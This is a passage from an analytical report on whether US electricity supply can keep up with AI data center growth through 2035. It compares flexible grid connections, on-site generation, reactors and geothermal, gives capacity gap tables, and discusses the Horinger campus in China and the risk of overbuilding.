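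The comparison also leaves out piston engines, which may be the strongest alternative to solar. An owner who orders them now could have power in about 28 months, only four months later than with the solar site. In West Texas, engines would be the better choice if their electricity cost less than about $0.19 per kWh, which seems likely in a state with cheap gas. This makes solar's advantage look less certain, but it doesn't weaken the case for paying more to get power early.

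### Flexible grid connections

A data center may be able to connect to the grid sooner if it agrees to use less grid power in the few hours a year when demand peaks. It can pause work, move work to another site, or run on its own batteries and generators during those hours.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimated how much constant new demand the existing system could serve this way. It took hourly demand in 22 regions covering 95% of US peak load and added new load until the total would exceed the peak planners had prepared for.

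| Share of new load's annual energy cut | Equivalent full shutdown | New load | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 hours a year | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 44 hours | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 88 hours | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

For the 100,000-chip site, a 0.5% cut costs about $10.5 million a year in lost computing. Connecting one year earlier is worth 200 times that.

But the Duke estimates leave out limits on how much electricity power lines can carry and how quickly power plants can start and stop. *Shift or curtail* (2026) adds that the method doesn't show where on the network the cuts would have to happen. Norris and colleagues themselves warn that the country will still need new plants and lines.

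*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) tested the idea with a more detailed model of 16 US regions. The model kept power plants and storage at 2024 levels and put new data centers wherever the grid could best take them.

| New load | Energy cut | Average hours with cuts per year | Longest cut in any region | Regions with a cut deeper than 90% |
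|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | Under 0.1% | 2 | 3 hours | 7 of 16 |
| 50 GW | Under 0.1% | 16 | 8 hours | 14 |
| 75 GW | 0.2% | 62 | 15 hours | 14 |
| 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 43 hours | 15 |
| 150 GW | 1.5% | 459 | 137 hours | 15 |

The energy figures are close to Duke's, but at 50 GW, data centers in most regions would have to stop drawing nearly all their grid power for at least one hour a year. Norris and colleagues found that the new load could keep at least half its power in nearly 90% of the hours with cuts. Both findings can be true because the deepest cuts fall in only a few hours.

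Trials haven't come close to cuts that deep. The trial that Johnson and colleagues cite, at an operating AI data center, reduced power use by 25% for three hours. A data center that can't switch off almost completely therefore needs on-site power for its full load. The 131 MW site would need about 1 GWh of batteries to run for eight hours, half as much as the off-grid solar design needs, and no solar panels. Diesel generators would also work, if regulators allow this use. Regulators typically limit backup generators to between 200 and 500 hours a year, far more than the 50 GW case requires. *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections* (2026) notes that most data centers already have backup generators, which can replace the missing grid power before any computing job slows down.

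Location is a harder problem. EPRI's middle forecast is that data centers will add 49 GW of peak load between 2024 and 2030. Developers have announced sites that would put about 13 GW of it in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, but EPRI's model would place less than 4 GW there. If the announced sites were built without new power plants, data centers in that region would face power cuts in more than 550 hours a year, which is more than most permits for diesel generators allow. The South Atlantic and Texas are among the six regions where the planned load would push cuts above a 0.1% limit.

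The AI Energy Management Alliance, which Google, Nvidia and others launched in September 2026, says flexible data centers could add about 100 GW to the existing grid. Johnson and colleagues consider about half of that practical, even with ideal sites, and they call their results upper bounds. A forecaster could use 50 GW as a ceiling and assume much less for the sites developers have chosen.

The time a flexible connection saves depends on the utility. Norris and colleagues found that some utilities reported waits of seven to ten years for ordinary large connections. In 2022 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, set up an interim process for large users who wanted to connect within two years, and proposed letting flexible users connect more megawatts. A flexible connection can also be temporary, with the cuts in power ending once the utility finishes its upgrades.

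### Batteries, old coal plants and sites abroad

Grid batteries can make room for some data centers without any cuts. In Johnson and colleagues' model, the grid could take 10 GW of new load just by discharging existing batteries at better times. About 90% of that load would go to California, Texas and the southern mountain states, which have the most suitable storage. Somewhere between 10 and 25 GW of new load, the batteries start to run out before the peak ends. New battery projects take two or three years.

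Keeping an old coal plant open is quicker still, because it already has a grid connection, a fuel supply and a trained crew. RAND expects 22 GW from delaying half of the scheduled coal and gas retirements, but this would preserve existing supply rather than add to it. Johnson and colleagues assume that every plant running in 2024 stays open, so adding RAND's 22 GW to their 50 GW from flexible connections would count some plants twice. Owners may have to pay for major repairs, and emissions would rise. In the model, the extra electricity from existing plants produces more carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour than the grid does now.

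Companies can also look for sites that already have power. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck — it's energy production* describes former cryptocurrency mines with large grid connections and cooling systems. For example, the mining company Hut 8 signed a $7 billion lease in late 2025 to provide data center space for AI.

Sites abroad are useful for the same reason. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 GW in six countries, but this is announced capacity, so it needs discounting too. Applying the 27% share that RAND kept for planned US power would leave 6.5 GW. A country with spare capacity can power a data center as soon as it is built, while one that needs a new heavy-duty turbine has to join the same queue as US buyers. Moving a campus abroad also lowers the power needed in the US without changing the world total, so it helps with a forecast of one company's computing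 but not with a forecast of US capacity.

| Substitute | Time to power | Possible scale | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-grid solar and batteries | About 2 years, perhaps 3 | No national estimate | 45 square miles or more per GW |
| Flexible grid connection | 2 years or less in the best case | Up to 50 GW | Near-total cuts for a few hours a year |
| Better use of existing grid batteries | No construction needed | About 10 GW | Only a few regions |
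| Delayed coal and gas retirements | No construction needed | 22 GW by 2030 | Repairs and emissions |
| Sites abroad | From when the building is ready to the early 2030s | Perhaps 6–7 GW of 24 GW announced | Spare local power |

### The business case for plants that open after 2030

Early power is valuable only if nothing else can arrive sooner. By the same formula, waiting six years for a reactor costs about $1.58 per kWh, more than any of the alternatives in the earlier table. The formula somewhat disadvantages reactors, which can run much longer than 27 years, but no plausible saving on electricity would make up the difference. For a geothermal plant that matches Cape Station's 39 months from first drilling to operation, the wait costs about $0.74 per kWh. A developer with hot rock, permits and an available drilling rig could therefore get power sooner than by waiting five years for a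 grid connection.

By the time most new reactors open, the data centers that needed power in 2028 will already have it, so a reactor will have to compete on price. An off-grid solar site will have little reason to switch, because most of its cost is upfront. A gas site still has to buy fuel, and in the smaller gas plants that Newkirk and colleagues model, each extra dollar per million British thermal units (MMBtu) in the gas price adds about 1.16 cents per kWh to the cost of electricity.

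The plants can be compared roughly by spreading their construction costs over 25 years at 7%. At $11,600 per kilowatt, TerraPower's 2021 estimate for Kemmerer, the capital cost alone is 12.3 cents per kWh if the plant runs at 92.5% of capacity. The owner of a running gas plant would save money by switching to that reactor only if gas cost more than $10.60 per MMBtu. At the $5,500 per kilowatt that Fervo expects for its second phase, geothermal's capital cost is 5.8 cents per kWh and the break-even gas price is about $5. Newkirk and colleagues use a gas price of $7.70 for eastern Colorado, so geothermal could compete there, while a first-of-a-kind reactor would need a buyer who pays extra for carbon-free power.

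Flexible data centers could shrink the market further. Duke's Nicholas Institute found in a later report that flexibility could significantly reduce the new capacity data centers need over the next five to ten years, and shift construction from gas toward renewables. The first advanced reactors should open in the same period.

Continued AI growth would help plants that open later, because the grid's spare capacity can be used only once and the best solar sites will fill up. Johnson and colleagues find that if data centers add 150 GW and nobody builds new plants, wholesale electricity prices end up 28% higher than they would with new construction. A developer with a reactor ready then could charge more for its power. A 345 MW Natrium that let a data center open a year sooner than any alternative would be worth about $6.3 billion in computing at October's rent of $2.74, which is more than TerraPower's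 estimate of the cost of building Kemmerer.

Reactor and geothermal developers can't count on power staying scarce into the 2030s, so they have good reason to sign long, binding contracts now, while buyers urgently need it. Most reactor deals so far let the technology company withdraw before construction, which leaves the developer with the risk that a faster source will supply the company first.

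## Testing an AI growth forecast against power supply

The table gives three opening dates for an order placed in December 2026, to show whether a faster source could reach the customer before a reactor. The capacity columns show how many gigawatts of firm capacity the United States could plausibly add between the start of 2026 and the end of each year, including plants ordered before December 2026.

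| Source | Earliest | Likely | Late | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site engines, small turbines and fuel cells | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 10–26 | 30–49 | 80–105 |
| Off-grid solar and batteries | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| Solar, wind and batteries on the grid | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 33 | 55 | 80–110 |
| Enhanced geothermal | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.5–0.9 | 2–5 |
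| Reactor uprates (and restarts under way) | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2 | 2–7 | 5–9 |
| Large gas plant | 2030 | 2032–33 | 2034 | 8–14 | 14–23 | 65–100 |
| Advanced reactor | 2032 | 2034–35 | 2038 | 0 | 0–0.05 | 0–2 |
| Large reactor | 2035 | 2037 | 2041 | 0 | 0 | 0–2 |

Most of the dates come from the schedules worked out earlier for each source. For an advanced reactor, the likely date assumes a permit application at the end of 2027, a 20-month review and the first nuclear concrete in January 2030. Construction would take three years and testing one, ending in January 2034, and the 44% overrun typical of large dams would add 21 months.

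The late date for off-grid solar takes into account an objection Horton raises in *AI is going to run out of power* (2026). She accepts that panels and batteries could power a 100 MW data center quickly, but argues that a gigawatt site also needs made-to-order high-voltage transformers, which have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait for a power plant's main transformers at three to four years. A developer who already has transformers on order can still build in two years.

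The capacity figures are rougher than the dates. The on-site figures are based on capacity doubling during 2028, from the 5–13 GW that Cleanview's chief executive expects at the end of 2027, and continuing to grow after 2030 at the pace of 2029 and 2030. For large gas plants, the 2030 range is 14 GW, from the queue example, to 23 GW, the firm part of the nearly 30 GW in EIA data that CSIS cited. The 2035 range is based on US buyers continuing to get 43% of turbine capacity, their share of 2025 orders. GE Vernova's planned output would then add about 50 GW of firm US capacity from 2031 to 2035, and Siemens Energy's current output would add another 26 GW.

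Solar farms and batteries added after 2030 get between half and all of the credit that earlier ones got. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues explain that the credit falls because, once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover short peaks, the remaining risk comes from longer peaks, and another four-hour battery does little to help with those.

### The gap in 2028, 2030 and 2035

This capacity must first replace retiring plants (about 44 GW of firm capacity by 2030) and meet growth in other users' demand (51 GW). CSIS reported that, as recently as 2023, people expected 70–100 GW of coal plants to close by 2035, which is 59–84 GW of firm capacity. Owners have since postponed many closures, but the plants are old, and CSIS expects retirements to speed up again in the mid-2030s.

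| Firm GW since the start of 2026 | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plants on the grid | 43–50 | 72–86 | 152–228 |
| On-site generators | 10–26 | 30–49 | 80–105 |
| Plants that close | −26 | −44 | −59 to −84 |
| Growth in other users' peak demand | −31 | −51 | −102 |
| Left for new data centers | −4 to 19 | 7 to 40 | 46 to 172 |

Subtracting the same 51 GW for other users from RAND's 82 GW for 2030 leaves 31 GW, which is within the range. Data centers that agree to cut their grid use when demand peaks could use up to 50 GW more.

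EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that US AI data centers will reach 50 GW by 2030. The data centers probably had 15–21 GW at the start of 2026, though EPRI's starting figure was 5 GW, so they would need another 29–45 GW. From either starting point, about 15 GW would be added by the end of 2028. Horton extends the same growth for five more years and gets 500 GW in 2035. If those data centers ran at full power all year, they would use about 4,380 TWh, nearly as much as all US power plants generated in 2025.

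McKinsey's *Powering AI* forecasts much faster growth to 2030 for all US data centers, including those that don't run AI. Their computing equipment would draw 121 GW in 2030, up from about 37 GW. With cooling and other overhead, that increase would require about 120 GW of new power. McKinsey expects a sevenfold increase by 2035, or about 317 GW of new power at the same overhead.

The next table shows the supply left for data centers minus each demand forecast, in gigawatts rounded to the nearest five. A minus sign means a shortage.

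| Demand forecast | Cuts at peak times | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI, extended by Horton | None | −20 to +5 | −40 to +10 | −450 to −305 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, extended by Horton | 50 GW | +30 to +55 | +10 to +60 | −400 to −255 |
| McKinsey | None | −60 to −35 | −115 to −80 | −270 to −145 |
| McKinsey | 50 GW | −10 to +15 | −65 to −30 | −220 to −95 |

The 50 GW forecast for 2030 is therefore achievable, but probably only if some data centers accept cuts. The surplus in that row is also too large, because ordinary data centers will use some of the power. Anthropic said in 2025 that US AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, two years sooner than in this forecast. Without cuts, that would leave a shortage of 10–40 GW.

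A forecast of 100 GW is much harder to meet. In Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) says US AI data centers could reach that level by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Even with 50 GW of flexible connections, the power balance in 2030 would range from a shortage of about 30 GW to a surplus of about 10 GW.

McKinsey estimates a smaller shortage in 2030, of 30–55 GW. It starts with 40 GW of spare capacity and 100 GW of committed plants, then subtracts 50–75 GW of retirements and 120 GW of demand growth. But McKinsey also gives 120 GW as the figure for data centers alone, so the estimate seems to leave out other users. Including their 51 GW would raise the shortage to 81–106 GW, close to the range in the table without cuts.

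The shortages projected for 2035 are much less certain than those for 2030. The projection depends on manufacturers keeping to their current plans, but nine years is long enough to build new factories. CSIS notes that US companies added over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, or about 44 GW a year. Companies couldn't repeat that by 2030 with the turbines now on order, but they could in the 2030s if buyers commit early enough.

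### From power to computing

A shortage of power slows AI by less than the missing gigawatts suggest, because chips do more work per watt each year. The growth in computing power is:

growth in computing = growth in power × growth in efficiency.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the efficiency gain at roughly 40% a year. Records for the largest data centers give a similar figure. Epoch AI reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months, a factor of 2.3 a year, and the record for computing capacity every seven months, a factor of 3.3 a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.43, or a gain of about 43% a year in computing capacity per unit of power.

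Computing power takes ln 10 ÷ ln(g) years to reach ten times today's level, where g is the factor by which it grows each year. The table starts in December 2026 and assumes that efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 each year.

| Growth in power per year | Growth in computing per year | Years to 10 times | 10 times reached | 100 times reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 3.1 times | 2.0 | End of 2028 | Early 2031 |
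| 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 3.1 | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
| 1.26 times | 1.8 times | 4.1 | End of 2030 | Early 2035 |
| None | 1.4 times | 6.8 | Late 2033 | Mid-2040 |

The 1.26 row shows what US supply could support without cuts at peak times. If AI companies got all of the 40 GW at the top of the supply range, their total power would grow from about 18 GW at the start of 2026 to 58 GW at the end of 2030, or 26% a year. With another 50 GW from flexible connections, it would reach 108 GW, or 43% a year. Computing power would then double every year and grow tenfold in 3.3 years.

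These rates apply to the country as a whole. One company can grow faster for a few years by taking a larger share of the power, and the power used by the largest training runs will probably grow faster in this way.

Better software can also get more useful work from the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work. A forecaster estimating how many agents companies can run should multiply by that factor too, though one year of data is weak evidence that it will last.

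### How the date of a forecast changes the answer

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about 2.1 years, so a site that starts construction today would open around January 2029. New reactors and newly ordered turbines therefore matter little to forecasts for 2027 or 2028, which depend on sites that companies have already built or started and on generators they have already ordered.

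If computing power is growing by a factor of 3.1 each year and every new site opens six months late, companies will have 43% less computing power at the end of 2027 than they planned. But that delay can't push an AI milestone back by much more than six months unless the shortage also slows the research that leads to it.

The growth rate of electric power matters more each year for a milestone in the 2030s. Suppose a forecaster thinks some ability will take 100 times today's computing power. If electric power grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, AI will reach that level in early 2031, before most large gas plants ordered now are running. If it grows by a factor of 1.26 a year, AI will reach that level in 2035, and plants ordered in the next few years will affect whether it does so on time.

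Even then, reactors would contribute little. Suppose US AI has 100 GW in 2035 and computing power is growing 2.1 times a year. Adding 2 GW of advanced reactors would bring a milestone forward by about ten days. If technology companies took up every option in their reactor deals, the resulting 6.4 GW would bring it forward by about a month. Adding 50 GW of new gas plants would bring it forward by more than six months. Reactors could matter much more to forecasts for 2040, provided developers finish the first ones and then build many copies.

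### Whether power limits AI

In March 2025, CSIS called electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity, arguing that the country had effectively no spare firm capacity. Nameplate capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, but wind and solar had replaced coal plants, so firm capacity had stagnated and might have fallen. CSIS also wrote that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already owned.

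Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are just as pessimistic about the grid, calculating that spare capacity is close to zero and will be negative by 2027. PJM's capacity auction for 2027–28 left it with a reserve of 14.4%, below its 20% target. Since 2020, developers there have given up on about 24 GW of projects that had signed agreements, so these agreements haven't guaranteed new supply. The researchers also describe utilities that promise a data center 500 MW for 2027 and later delay it to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

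SemiAnalysis expects on-site generators to fill the gap, so it doesn't conclude that AI will run out of power. It writes that getting around the turbine shortage "proved far easier than many had feared". Its demand forecast is also far higher than older ones. The 80 GW that CSIS gave as the total for 2030 came from SemiAnalysis, which now expects companies to add 84 GW, apparently in 2030 alone.

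Ostrovsky thinks US power supply will probably keep up with demand. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power, even at a high price. US generation hasn't grown in decades, but neither has demand, and electricity prices have stayed roughly flat after inflation since the early 2000s. He takes this as a sign that supply would have grown if customers had wanted more.

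Several other analysts hold versions of this view. Levitt and Giuffre of S&P Global expect demand to outgrow the grid, but think companies will meet it by paying extra for fast off-grid power. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the country has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to the right places. NCEA, an energy research group, says in *The Rise of AI* that AI needs 75–100 GW of new generation by 2030, mostly from gas. It considers this technically possible and attributes most of the obstacles to institutions and regulation.

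The two camps differ partly because they measure spare capacity differently. CSIS and SemiAnalysis count what is left in the hours of highest demand, after setting aside a reserve for breakdowns. The optimists rely on the Duke study of flexible data centers, which counts what is left in all the other hours. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) concluded from that study that about 100 GW could connect soon without new plants or grid upgrades. This overstates the finding, because the study left out the limits of power lines.

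A lot depends on whether data centers will cut their power use. McKinsey finds they have shown little willingness so far, and Ostrovsky himself says they would already be doing it if it were easy. The best evidence that they will would be signed contracts for several gigawatts of interruptible power.

The two sides also disagree about how much faster suppliers deliver when buyers pay more. Makers of engines and fuel cells have expanded quickly in response to high prices, as one would expect from Ostrovsky's argument. For heavy-duty turbines and large transformers, a higher price mostly determines who gets the next machine. Paying more is also a slow way to overcome local opposition. Horton reports that New York State put a moratorium on new data centers in 2026, and McKinsey counts 4 GW of projects that developers postponed in the first three months of that year because of community action.

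Sources disagree about how far data center construction is falling behind. Horton, citing Bloomberg, writes that only a third of the 12 GW of US campuses planned for 2026 were under construction. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think reports of delays are often exaggerated, and expect companies to add 21 GW that year. Counting the chips that companies have bought but can't switch on would help show whether power is limiting growth. If that number were growing, power would be the limit, but if nearly every chip went into service within a few months of delivery, the limit would be chips or money.

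So far the optimists have the better record. Since CSIS published its warning, companies have kept setting new records for the largest data center, and AI capacity worldwide reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025. But Ostrovsky's example of speed, a 140 MW data center that xAI brought online in 122 days, relied on rented generators that few others can now get. Buyers willing to pay high prices will probably find enough power for 50 GW of US AI capacity by 2030. The pessimists have the stronger case on 100 GW by then, because buyers would need most of the new supply as well as large cuts in power use at peak times.

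### Power without enough chips: Horinger

China has plenty of electricity, yet its AI data centers are much smaller than the largest American ones. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the biggest in China, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove, and calculated that four buildings, three of which were running, could support 286 MW of computing equipment.

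Cottier and Bye estimate from Huawei's chip sales that those three buildings hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. They calculate that this is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Trends in AI* gives Colossus 2's capacity as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would make the share about 5%.

Part of the gap comes from less efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the running equipment draws 170 MW, so the campus gets about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Nvidia's B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s and draws about 2,000 watts including its share of the server's power, which works out to 1,250 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The campus cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Huawei is paying about as much per gigawatt as US companies do, for less than half the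 computing.

The campus also has room for more chips than it holds. About 76% of the racks in the surrounding development zone are in use, and Epoch AI assumes the same share for each building on the campus. When the fourth building opens, Epoch AI expects the equipment to draw 216 MW, although the cooling could support 286 MW. Some racks may be empty for lack of customers, but Huawei also has trouble making enough chips, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's expected 2028 supply of this memory, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

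Epoch AI projects that, even with its planned growth, the Horinger campus in China will have the computing power of 141,000 Nvidia H100 chips in early 2028. It expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at that time, 26 times as many. Horinger is a single campus, and two others in China may be slightly larger.

Forecasts for the US need the same check. A country can use only as much computing power as both its chips and its power supply allow. *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. If US capacity grew that fast and energy efficiency improved 1.4 times a year, power demand would grow about 1.8 times a year, from 18 GW at the start of 2026 to 57 GW at the end of 2027 and about 103 GW at the end of 2028.

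The supply estimates allow at most 37 GW at the end of 2028 without cuts, or 87 GW with them. On that trend, power becomes the tighter limit by the end of 2028 at the latest. The IEA expects the memory chip shortage to last at least through 2027, which could delay this because fewer chips would need less power.

### If demand falls short

Plants could also be finished after the demand for them has gone. Lovins (2025) warns of an overbuild costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that in 1999 the US coal industry claimed information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Data centers used only 4.4% in 2023, according to CSIS. Lovins also says that AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year. That is far above Epoch AI's figure of 40% a year for chips, so he is probably including better software. At his rate, after 20 months companies could do ten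 times as much computing with the same power. Ostrovsky replies that larger models and more customers have so far outweighed the savings.

McKinsey finds that requests for grid connections total nine times its forecast of new demand to 2030. Projects with contracts or a high chance of going ahead within a year total twice the forecast. After the utility AEP Ohio imposed stricter terms on large users, their requests fell from 30 GW to 5.6 GW. A utility that had built for the full 30 GW would have had about five times the capacity it needed.

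McKinsey nevertheless considers a shortage more likely than a glut. In its figures, spare capacity and committed plants, minus retirements, come to 65–90 GW in 2030, so demand growth would have to be 25–46% below McKinsey's 120 GW before there was a surplus. If there were one, owners could close old coal plants sooner, and other customers could use the new plants.

That reassurance applies only to plants on the grid. An off-grid gas plant has one customer, and if the data center closes, the owner can sell the engines but not the pipeline or the foundations. A large plant ordered now faces a different risk because it won't open until after 2030. McKinsey expects demand to grow more slowly then, as companies replace old chips with more efficient ones instead of adding buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues warn that turbine orders may be near a temporary peak, and report that many more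 turbines are now for sale on the secondary market.

Transformer makers are as wary of expanding at full speed as turbine makers are. Horton writes that ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff after the construction boom of the early 2000s. This caution makes a glut less likely but prolongs shortages. If AI spending fell in 2027, developers would cancel orders and suppliers would postpone new factories. AI companies would have all the power they needed for a few years, but if demand recovered around 2030, they would again have to wait years for large turbines.
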